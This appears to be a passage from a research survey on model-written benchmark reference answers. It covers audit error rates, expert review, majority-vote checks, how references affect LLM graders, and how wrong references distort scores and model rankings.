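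In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write sets of questions with reference answers. Each model wrote a question and its answer together, without sampling candidate answers, so the results describe references produced in a single call. Two people checked 150 items chosen to cover different levels of quality, 25 from each of six models. Both finished rating 146 of the items, and at least one of them saw a fatal flaw in five of those (3.4%).

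The raters disagreed about four of those five. Counting only the fatal flaws that both raters saw lowers the rate from 3.4% to 0.7%. They also rated the correctness of each answer key from 1 to 5, but their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha can be this low even when raters rarely disagree, if nearly all their ratings are at the top of the scale. Zheng and colleagues treat these ratings as only qualitative, so the audit gives no rate of correct keys. The rate of fatal flaws doesn't provide one either, because a fatal flaw may be something other than a wrong answer.

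*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can assess their own limits, reports an even lower error rate of 0.24%. One of its authors checked 420 items that models had written and verified, and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. The author classified only one of these as a labelling error and attributed the rest to ambiguous items or to mistakes in extracting the answer from a model's response. The error rate depends heavily on that classification. When five people labelled 600 items without seeing the existing labels, they agreed unanimously on 85.5%.

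The intervals in the following table assume simple random samples, which is not true of BenchBench or MIRROR, and they cover only chance variation.

| Audit | What counted as a fault | Faulty items | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X-Coder* | Wrong golden solution | 19 of 150 | 12.7% | 8% to 19% |
| *MeditronFO* | Factual error | 6 of 60 | 10.0% | 5% to 20% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Wrong label or no correct option | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 3.5% to 15% |
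| Zheng and colleagues | Fatal flaw, according to either rater | 5 of 146 | 3.4% | 1.5% to 8% |
| *MIRROR* | Genuine labelling error | 1 of 420 | 0.24% | 0.04% to 1.3% |

### How the audit's design changes the rate

The choice of sample can change an error rate more than the quality of the answers does. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of memory in long conversations with images and sound, three annotators checked 100 items and judged the reference answer correct in 69% of cases. But the builders had deliberately filled the sample with doubtful items. Of the 100, 70 had failed a preliminary check and 30 had passed it. The reference was correct for 55.7% of the first group and all of the second:

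0.70 × 55.7% + 0.30 × 100% = 69%

The released benchmark contained few of the doubtful items. Of its 784 answerable questions, 740 had passed the preliminary check, and people had verified and restored the other 44. After checking more items from the group that passed, the builders estimated that 97.8% of the released answers were correct. The weighting is sound, but the estimate counts all 44 restored items as correct because people had already approved them. The remaining errors mostly involved fine visual details, such as object counts and illegible price tags.

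The sample served its original purpose by showing that the preliminary check separated good items from bad ones. A builder who also wants to estimate how often the answers are correct overall can oversample doubtful items and weight the results, as long as the audit includes enough items that looked fine.

Checkers who see the reference answer may miss errors, because it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to notice that it is wrong. In the audit of *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models with misleading context, two people checked each of 150 items, and both approved 149. The six annotators had not helped to build the items, but they came from the same research group and saw the reference answer as they worked. They might have found more errors by answering each question first. The result is still good evidence that the supplied texts support the answers, which is what the annotators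 had to decide.

### When experts review every answer

Some builders use models to produce drafts and have experts review every item. The share that experts reject is sometimes quoted as an error rate, but experts also reject correct answers for other reasons.

*XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark about very long documents, has one of the highest rejection rates. Models generated 3,550 candidate questions that passed automatic filters. Then 194 experts with access to the full documents answered the questions again and marked the supporting pages. Only 2,104 items (59.3%) passed this review. The automatic filters were therefore not enough on their own, but the other 40.7% were not all wrong, because the experts also rejected ambiguous questions and answers without clear evidence.

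*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure much closer to sampling and judging, with people as the judges. The benchmark covers how 11 fictional characters would react in 64 situations. For each pair of character and situation, systems built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote a candidate response. Three experts compared the candidates without knowing which model wrote each one. If all three experts chose the same candidate and wanted no changes, it became the reference. Otherwise, a senior expert chose or edited a candidate, wrote a new response, or discarded the pair.

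The senior expert was involved in about two-thirds of the final references. The experts changed an average of about 15% of the words in the candidates they selected, and they removed 31 of the 704 pairs. Neither figure is an error rate, because an edit may only improve the wording and a pair may be unsuitable whatever the answer. But they show how often a first-choice candidate fell short of what the experts wanted in a final reference. Even with the model names hidden, the experts strongly preferred Gemini, which supplied 497 of the 673 selected candidates.

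A second team of four experts, who had not worked on the benchmark, then audited 176 finished questions. The questions are multiple choice, and the wrong options are responses that experts had approved for other characters. Three of the experts answered without seeing the stored answers. All three chose the stored answer for 157 questions (89.2%), and two of the three chose it for the other 19. The fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every stored answer. Although the audit found no errors in the 176 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

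This is a much stronger check than asking people to approve an answer they can see. But the format sets an easier standard, since the key only has to fit the character better than three responses written for somebody else. If the same response were used as a free-text reference, it would also have to represent everything else the character might plausibly do.

Peng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen all 673 questions with the answer key visible, and it found no problems. The model may have been right every time, since the experts eventually kept all the keys they audited. But at the experts' rate of initial disagreement, a team of three people would have disagreed at first on about 73 of the 673 questions, and the model's report didn't identify which ones.

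*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why experts reject items. Models used curriculum documents and school books to write questions about English and Kiswahili for early reading lessons. For English, one expert reviewed 140 items, dropped 3 and rewrote 7. For Kiswahili, a first expert reviewed 150, dropped 12 and corrected 9. A second expert, a native speaker, then dropped 3 of the remaining 138 and edited another 10.

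In total, experts rejected 10% of the Kiswahili items and 2% of the English ones. Most of the Kiswahili items dropped in the first review were duplicates, and others gave away the answer in the question. Some questions in both languages had more than one defensible answer. The English edits mostly corrected labels, such as the reading skill a question tests. The native speaker's edits are more worrying because most of them added valid answers that the models had left out and the first expert had missed. This benchmark's graders accept minor spelling differences but not synonyms, so a correct response gets no credit if the reference omits it.

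Before the experts' review, the builders also removed every question that all ten models on a test panel had answered correctly (217 of the 377 English questions and 85 of the 307 Kiswahili ones), which left a harder set. Questions that models disagree about are more likely to have faulty keys, so the rejection rates probably overstate how common faulty keys were in the original sets.

### Does agreement among models show that a key is wrong?

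During development, Lelièvre and colleagues found some of the missing answers because many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. This suggests an easy way to audit an answer key by looking for questions on which most models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that signal is on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions.

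They collected answers from ten models and flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the published one. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions by searching authoritative sources, such as official databases of software vulnerabilities and internet standards.

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published answer correct | 653 | 65.4% |
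| Published answer wrong, majority correct | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One of the wrong published answers gave the length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes, while most models correctly answered 52. But replacing every published answer with the models' majority answer would have corrected 238 answers and replaced 653 correct ones with wrong ones.

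This doesn't mean that a majority of models is usually wrong, because the flags cover only 2.3% of the questions. On most of the others, the models either agreed with the key or had no majority against it. Selecting only the questions where a majority conflicts with the key overrepresents those with wrong keys and those that mislead models. Suppose 200 of 10,000 keys are wrong and a majority of models disagrees with 150 of them. If the models also share a mistake on 400 of the 9,800 questions with correct keys, 550 questions are flagged. Of these, 27% have wrong keys, compared with 2% of all questions in the benchmark.

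For the same reason, 23.8% is not the error rate of these benchmarks. The confirmed errors are about 0.5% of all questions, but that is a minimum, because the method misses wrong keys when the models agree with the key or scatter over several answers. Of the 1,140 flags, 795 came from AthenaBench, so the shares in the table reflect that benchmark more than the other seven.

GPT-5.4 gave the verdicts, and it was also one of the ten models that had answered the questions. This is less of a problem than if it had judged from memory, because it had access to sources, and it often agreed with the published answer over the majority answer. Two people checked 50 of its verdicts, confirmed 46, found two wrong and could not settle the other two. Some cases are debatable even with sources. In one, an official record gave two severity ratings for the same software flaw. The published answer matched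 one and the majority answer matched the other, and GPT-5.4 marked the published answer wrong.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), seven model runs sometimes all chose the same option, and it differed from the answer key. The paper treats this as a reason to review the question but "not evidence of a label error", since the models may lack the same knowledge or misread the question in the same way. A hand check of three disputed GPQA-Diamond questions found independent support for the key being wrong in only one, and another was ambiguous.

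These audits started with published keys, but a builder creating a reference has no key to compare with. In the 653 cases where most models rejected a correct key, a builder relying on voting would have adopted the majority's wrong answer as the reference.

### Error rates in human-made benchmarks

Human-made answer keys contain errors too, so a fair standard for model-written ones is well short of perfection. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The rate varies with the questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), 373 questions from a sample of MMLU matched questions in MMLU-Redux, an expert-reviewed version, and the experts had marked 9 of them (2.4%) as flawed. Automatic checks based on models' answer probabilities caught only two to four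 of those nine, no better than the model judges did on BenchMaker and the medical corpus.

Errors can also pass from one benchmark to another when someone converts an old benchmark into a new one or checks the new one against it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answer keys in GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, to GSM8K's original reference answers.

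BenchMaker's 7.5% error rate is close to MMLU's, though its wide interval also includes rates half and twice as high. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were different people who checked different questions and defined errors differently. Harder human-made benchmarks, such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, have had much higher error rates.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect of difficulty in a synthetic benchmark. It uses pairs of conversations in which one contains a deliberate flaw, so the label was known from the start. A second model checked that the flaw was present and was the only one. After 21 models judged the pairs, a human audit found that the wrong labels were concentrated among the pairs the models found hardest, and Tang and colleagues removed the most difficult ones. The average error rate can therefore be much lower than the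 rate among the hardest questions, which are also the ones that separate the strongest models.

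## Does a model-written reference grade answers as well as a human-written one?

To test a reference answer, a builder can have a grader mark the same answers several times, with a different reference each time, and compare its verdicts with those of human experts. In the studies that have tried this, the reference's correctness mattered more than whether a human or a model wrote it. But a model's references are most likely to be wrong on hard questions, where a grader most needs help.

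### The same answers, graded with different references

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this question. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease on telephones should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose references GPT-4 wrote. They first checked these references and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with an area of 3 had an area of 0. They then corrected the references by hand.

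Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest. The table shows each grader's agreement with the human verdicts, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

| Grader | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
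| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A weak grader with a human-written reference agreed with experts more often than a stronger grader with a reference it wrote itself. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, against 68% for GPT-4o. Yet its agreement with the experts was 0.63 when it had their reference, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own. The margins of error on these agreement scores are about ±0.05, so the difference is probably real. A benchmark builder with a limited budget may therefore gain more from correct references than from a better grader.

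The researchers also split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

| Grader | Right: none | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: none | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
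| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its verdicts were little better than chance, with or without its own reference. The human reference raised its agreement to 0.81. In a second task, where the grader had to pick the correct one of two answers, GPT-4o's own reference raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Writing an answer before grading seems to commit the model to that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

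The design favours the human references, however. The people marking the answers saw the human reference and were told to treat it as correct even if they noticed a mistake. If the reference was wrong and a model's answer was right, the answer counted as wrong, and a grader with the same reference got credit for rejecting it. The human references contain some slips. One gives 183,160,000 divided by 550,750,000 as 33.24%, when the result is 33.26%. That error is harmless because the reference then rounds to 33%, but larger ones would distort the comparison.

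### A correct reference from a model

Krumdick and colleagues then took only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its answers as verified model-written references. They also tried references from unrelated questions, and human-written references that people had edited to contain a mistake affecting the final answer. The figures cover all five graders.

| Reference | Agreement with human verdicts |
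|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The verified GPT-4o references closed about two thirds of the gap between having no reference and having a human one. The remaining difference is within the margins of error. It may also come from the marking rules, which counted an answer as wrong if its intermediate steps disagreed with those in the human reference. The edited references kept the style of the human ones but did far worse than no reference, so human authorship doesn't help a grader if the content is wrong.

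This result supports using model-written references only if someone has checked them. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly, so an unchecked key made from its answers would have contained roughly 60 wrong references.

### Unchecked references from a stronger model

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written references can help even when nobody checks them. Eleven open models, all less capable than GPT-4o, chose the better of two responses to an instruction. Accuracy is the share of the 1,385 test pairs on which a model chose the response that people had already preferred.

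| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | None | 72.3% |
| Existing | The grader's own answer | 73.3% |
| Existing | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| New | None | 73.7% |
| New | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

The paper's main result, a gain of 6.8 points, is the difference between the first row and the last, so it includes the effect of a better prompt. The reference itself added 5.4 points with the new prompt and only 1.7 with the existing one. The new prompt includes instructions to check facts against the reference, assess how closely each response matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. The last instruction suits tasks that call for a brief response, but it could lead the grader to penalise a correct answer for including more than the reference does.

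Weak graders gained the most from the reference. With the new prompt, the reference raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% when it graded with its own references, which fits its small gains in the finance study.

References can help even when they come from a weaker model than the grader. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without references, 85.6% with references from GPT-4o and 85.0% with references from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that was one of the worst graders in the study. References from the even smaller Tulu 2 7B barely helped (83.4%). A model that grades badly may still write decent answers, and seeing a complete response may help a grader notice which parts of the instruction matter.

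Benchmarks usually score one answer at a time, so the researchers also had the 11 models rate each response from 1 to 5. The new method with references raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. When the models compared pairs of responses, references also raised their agreement with each other from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. Higher agreement is convenient for anyone who has to change graders, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because graders would also agree more if they all followed the same wrong reference.

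These tests measured preferences between responses, which depend partly on format, length and how closely a response follows the instruction. An unchecked reference with a factual error can still be a good guide to those qualities, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether an answer to a finance question is correct.

### Rewriting 23 references by hand

Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references would help a strong grader. They used 319 pairs in which the worse response is designed to look appealing, such as through an engaging tone or neat formatting. They randomly picked 23 of the pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its own reference. One of the researchers rewrote those 23 references without seeing the two responses or knowing which one people preferred.

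| Grader | GPT-4o's references | With 23 rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.9% | 81.8% |

Each of these gains is about five or six pairs out of 319. GPT-4o's score couldn't fall, because it had misgraded all 23 pairs. The other three graders' gains are better evidence, although those graders probably made many of the same mistakes. The expert rewrote the references blind, and so couldn't tailor one to the response that ought to win.

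GPT-4o still got most of the 23 pairs wrong after the rewrite, so some of its errors must have had causes that better references can't fix, such as a bias toward the more appealing response.

### References for creative and professional writing

Feng and colleagues found the largest effect when they removed parts of the grading prompt for C3EBench, their benchmark of writing tasks. Thirty-six people with writing backgrounds rated nine models' responses to 200 of the benchmark's instructions. The researchers then checked how often their grader, GPT-5.2, preferred the same response in a pair as the human raters did.

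| Grading prompt | Fill a gap in a text | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Without a reference, the grader judged texts written from scratch barely better than a coin toss, which would score about 50%. If the test used one pair for each of the 50 instructions per task, agreement fell from 46 pairs to 28, a drop too large to be chance.

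It is surprising that a model as strong as GPT-5.2 relied so heavily on the reference, since GPT-4o matched people's choices 87% of the time without one in the study by Shi and colleagues. The instructions may partly explain this, because the researchers derived each one from the reference text, which contains many details of the intended result that a short instruction leaves out. They also designed the full prompt to include a reference, and a prompt written for grading without one might have done better.

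People wrote about nine in ten of these references, but the researchers didn't compare them with the model-written ones. The experiment therefore shows how much a reference can help, but not whether a person needs to write it.

### When a reference helps

These results are consistent if a reference helps mainly by giving the grader something it lacks. For a finance question, that is the correct answer and the steps that lead to it, and for a writing task, it is an example of professional work. A model's own answer provides neither, which explains why GPT-4o gained so little from its own references in both studies.

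In the leap-year question, for example, a grader that wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year will reject the correct answer of 4. If it first writes its own reference, that reference will be 5, which will make the rejection look better justified. If the reference instead lists 1896, 1904, 1908 and 1912 and gives the rule about century years, the grader can mark the answer correctly even if it lacked the rule beforehand.

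A merged reference could therefore help a grader that would rarely reach the same answer by itself, but it could not help on questions that all the models get wrong. A human reference has its greatest advantage on those questions, if the person writing it knows the answer.

### Graders that overrule the reference

The benefit of a reference also depends on the grader following it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the correct references for short factual questions with false ones. Some were plausible answers written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Others were random answers of the same type taken from other questions, such as Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

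Thirteen graders then marked two answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false reference. Their task was to grade by the reference provided. On SciQ, a science question set, GPT-4o did this 98.5% of the time with true references and 49.8% with random false ones. The next table, calculated from the paper's detailed results for SciQ, shows which answers the graders accepted when the reference was false.

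| Grader | Random: matching answer | Random: true answer | Plausible: matching answer | Plausible: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 19% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 58% | 94% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47% | 77% | 97% | 59% |

When the reference is false, a grader that always followed it would accept every answer that matched it and reject every true answer. When the false reference was random, GPT-4o rejected most of the matching answers but also most of the true ones, so overruling the reference rarely led it to accept a correct answer. Llama and Qwen accepted many more true answers, but Qwen was lenient in general, accepting 31% of the plausible false answers even when it had the true reference.

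The paper describes the weakness as common to all the graders, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Reasoning before grading may partly explain this. With random false references on SciQ, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version trained to reason lost 13.8.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random references, and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to write out its reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points with random references and reduced it to 17.8 with plausible ones. In the examples the researchers read, GPT-4o used the reasoning to argue that the reference was wrong.

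Graders overruled the reference most often on well-known, stable facts, and less often on facts that change quickly. This may be why GPT-4o followed the human references so well in the finance study, even on questions it had answered incorrectly. It probably didn't strongly favor any one accounting treatment for a telephone lease, and the worked answers included reasoning as well as a result. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule some of their deliberately wrong references, including one that had swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account, which none of the other four graders did.

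If a model wrote the reference, the grader is likely to share more of its mistakes. A grader may reject a mistake it recognises, but it will mark answers against the reference when it shares the mistake. Lee and colleagues kept only false references that contradicted the grader's own answer, except in one test. In that test, on questions from Google searches, they used the grader's own answer as the reference whenever it differed from the original, and accuracy was almost the same as with the original references.

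### Matching the reference and being true

An answer can go beyond its reference without being wrong. Suppose the reference for the leap-year question is just "4" and a model answers "4, namely 1896, 1904, 1908 and 1912". The reference doesn't support the list of years, although every year in it is correct. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two standards that treat this answer differently:

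- Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false.

To measure the difference, they took 300 questions with short references and had three small models answer each one. A person marked all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up facts where the reference wasn't enough to decide, and found 499 correct and 401 false. A second person independently marked 300 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.81 on the same scale as in the finance study. Seven graders then marked the answers, first with a prompt to judge faithfulness to the reference and then with one to judge factual correctness. The results for the two strongest graders differ sharply.

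| Grader | Standard in the prompt | Correct answers rejected | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 of 499 | 4 of 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 76 of 499 | 47 of 401 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 of 499 | 43 of 401 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 54 of 499 | 58 of 401 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. Its agreement with the human verdicts was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the other prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement was about 0.7 with both prompts. It seems to have applied the faithfulness prompt less literally. A builder can't assume that two strong graders will apply the same instruction in the same way.

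Extra detail in the answers caused much of the problem. When the researchers removed it from answers graded with the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A separate test with GPT-5-mini showed that the grading standard caused the difference, not the prompt's length or structure.

A grader prompted to check factual correctness must use its own knowledge to judge claims that the reference doesn't cover, and this can lead it to accept more false answers. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 false answers instead of 4. Llama 3 8B did much worse, accepting 117 of the 153 false answers that Mistral 7B had written. A reference can make up for a weak grader's gaps in knowledge, but only for claims it covers.

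A merged reference would probably cover more of these claims. But as with the bread dough question, a grader might expect answers to include every detail in a longer reference, so the prompt would have to list the required points and allow other true statements.

### Merged references remain untested

Nobody seems to have published a study that grades the same answers against both a merged reference and a single model's reference. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected references from five models and had each grader repeat its comparison with each reference. The majority verdict was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a single reference. Using three references instead of five lowered accuracy only slightly, to 82.2%.

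This method combines verdicts and keeps the references separate. The researchers also tried putting three references into one prompt. On the same four datasets, accuracy was 78.2% with a single reference, 76.2% when the grader judged an answer's overall similarity to all three, and 74.8% when it looked for the closest match. The prompts were worded differently, so the extra references may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the result suggests that a grader may work better with one text than with several, which is a modest argument for merging candidates before grading.

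The finance study's design would suit a direct test. The test would grade each answer against a single model's answer, the best candidate, a merged answer and a human reference. The experts would have to judge the answers without seeing any of these four references, so that no reference defined what counted as correct.

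## What do wrong reference answers do to scores and rankings?

The effect of wrong references on a benchmark's results depends on how many there are and on which models make the same mistakes.

### The score equation

Suppose a share K of the references are wrong. On the sound items, whose references are right, a model answers correctly with frequency a. On the other items, it earns a mark only by giving the same wrong answer as the reference, which it does with frequency p. Its observed score is

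observed score = (1 − K)a + Kp

If K = 10%, a = 80% and p = 10%, a model tested on 1,000 items earns 720 marks on the 900 sound items and 10 on the other 100, so it scores 73.0%. The equation assumes that the grader always follows the reference, but some graders don't always do so.

Wrong references usually lower scores, because p is usually smaller than a. After Yuan and colleagues added BenchMaker's two safeguards against wrong labels, the average error rate of 12 models on the hardest fifth of the mathematics questions fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. They suggest the wrong labels had made the models look worse than they were. The safeguards may also have removed some hard questions whose labels were correct.

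### When every model matches wrong references equally often

A ranking can survive lower scores. Yuan and colleagues assume that p is the same for two models with accuracies a and b. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's then removes p:

observed gap = (1 − K)(a − b)

The better model therefore still has the higher expected score. To test whether an observed gap could be chance, Yuan and colleagues divide it by its standard error. Correcting for wrong references divides both quantities by 1 − K, so K cancels out:

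z = (ā − b̄)√N / √(ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄))

Here ā and b̄ are the observed scores and N is the number of questions. They conclude that wrong references that favour neither model don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

This is correct for a gap already observed, but for a given true gap, wrong references shrink the gap a builder can expect to observe. To reach the same z, the benchmark needs about 1 / (1 − K)² times as many questions, or 1.23 times as many at K = 10% and 1.56 times as many at K = 20%.

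The number of questions needed can rise further because the standard error also changes. If two models have accuracies of 80% and 78% on sound items, and p is 10% for both, they score 73.0% and 71.2%, which are closer to 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Reaching z = 1.96, a common threshold for significance, takes about 3,200 questions with a perfect answer key and 4,800 with this one. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, and a test that compares them question by question would usually need fewer questions.

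Yuan and colleagues then give the probability that the higher-scoring model is better as 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula appears to be reversed. If one model scores 80% and another 75% on 500 questions, z is 1.9, and the formula gives the first model only a 3% chance of being better. A wider gap would make that chance even smaller. They also call 1 − Φ(z) a p-value in the appendix, which fits because it is the chance of a lead at least this large if the models were equally good. The probability of a correct ranking is roughly Φ(z), or 97% here, if there was no earlier reason to favour either model.

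### When one model shares more of the errors

Now suppose that model B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the references, and repeats many of its mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items | 80% | 78% |
| Wrong references matched | 10% | 60% |
| Marks from 900 sound items | 720 | 702 |
| Marks from 100 wrong references | 10 | 60 |
| Observed score | 73.0% | 76.2% |

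B is less accurate on the sound items but finishes 3.2 points ahead. In general, B overtakes A when

K(p_B − p_A) > (1 − K)(a − b)

The next table shows how much more often B has to match the wrong references to overcome a true gap of two points.

| Share of wrong references | Difference in p that cancels a 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98 points |
| 5% | 38 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 20% | 8 points |

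With 2% of references wrong, such a reversal is almost impossible. A smaller gap of half a point could still reverse at that error rate if the difference in p were about 25 points. The audits of model-written items found fault rates from under 1% to about 13%, which includes both safe and risky rates.

Adding questions of the same kind makes the wrong conclusion, that B is the better model, look more certain. The corrected formula gives that conclusion a probability of 95% with 1,000 questions and 99.95% with 4,000.

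### The engineering benchmark's defence

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* that errors in their reference answers affect all models equally and so don't distort the rankings. GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 questions and reference answers. Seven models answered about a tenth of the questions, and graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral compared each response with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30).

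To support their argument, Naser and colleagues report that the three leading models all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the items, which they take as a sign that those references are sound. The leading models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7%. Small models outscored the leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of items, though they would be expected to do so wherever they repeated a false reference that the leading models corrected.

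They also say that the model that wrote the references, the tested models and the graders share no training pipeline. That is hard to accept, because OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the references, GPT-5, which was tested, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which was one of the graders. GPT-5 ranked first and is the tested model most likely to share GPT-5 Mini's mistakes, though it may well have deserved its rank.

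The checks can't detect an error that the leading models share with the reference. If the reference for the leap-year question is 5 and all three models answer 5, they all get full marks, and the item counts as evidence that the references are sound. Score inversions may be rare even in a benchmark with many wrong references. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so GPT-5 Mini's errors may be more common among the leading models than among the small ones.

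Grading can also hide wrong references. A grader that overrules a wrong reference will give the correct answer a high score, and a grader marking a long response may take off only one point for a wrong figure. More than 1.7% of the references could therefore be wrong, although some of the items in that 1.7% may have correct references that the leading models failed to match.

The defence also relies on two assumptions that are in tension. Errors affect all models equally if the models share them to the same degree, but agreement between models is good evidence of a correct answer only if the models rarely share errors.

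The five-point scale also makes it harder to recover the true ranking of models from a grader's scores. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied when this is possible without any known correct marks. With right-or-wrong marks, it is possible if the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model and is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. With three or more levels, these conditions generally aren't enough, even with unlimited questions.

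Suppose a grader scores answers as wrong (1), partly right (2) or right (3), but gives half of the partly right answers a 1. Model A's answers are all partly right, so its true average is 2.0. Model B is right 40% of the time and wrong otherwise, so its true average is 1.8. The grader gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 1.8, so it ranks B above A even though it applies the same rule to both. Wrong references could cause the same pattern of grading errors.

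### Do models match their own references more often?

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), by several of BenchMaker's creators, tested whether models score higher on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote benchmarks with BenchMaker and took both their own and all the others'. To allow for differences in difficulty, the study divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same questions. On average, this relative score was higher on a model's own benchmark than on a human-made one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average accuracy were 60%, these differences would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

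To separate the possible causes, the researchers kept human-written questions and replaced only the labels with a model's own. That model's relative score rose by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Its choice of topics and its writing style had effects no larger than 0.025. Labels alone can therefore produce most of the advantage, although the seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should write fewer wrong labels.

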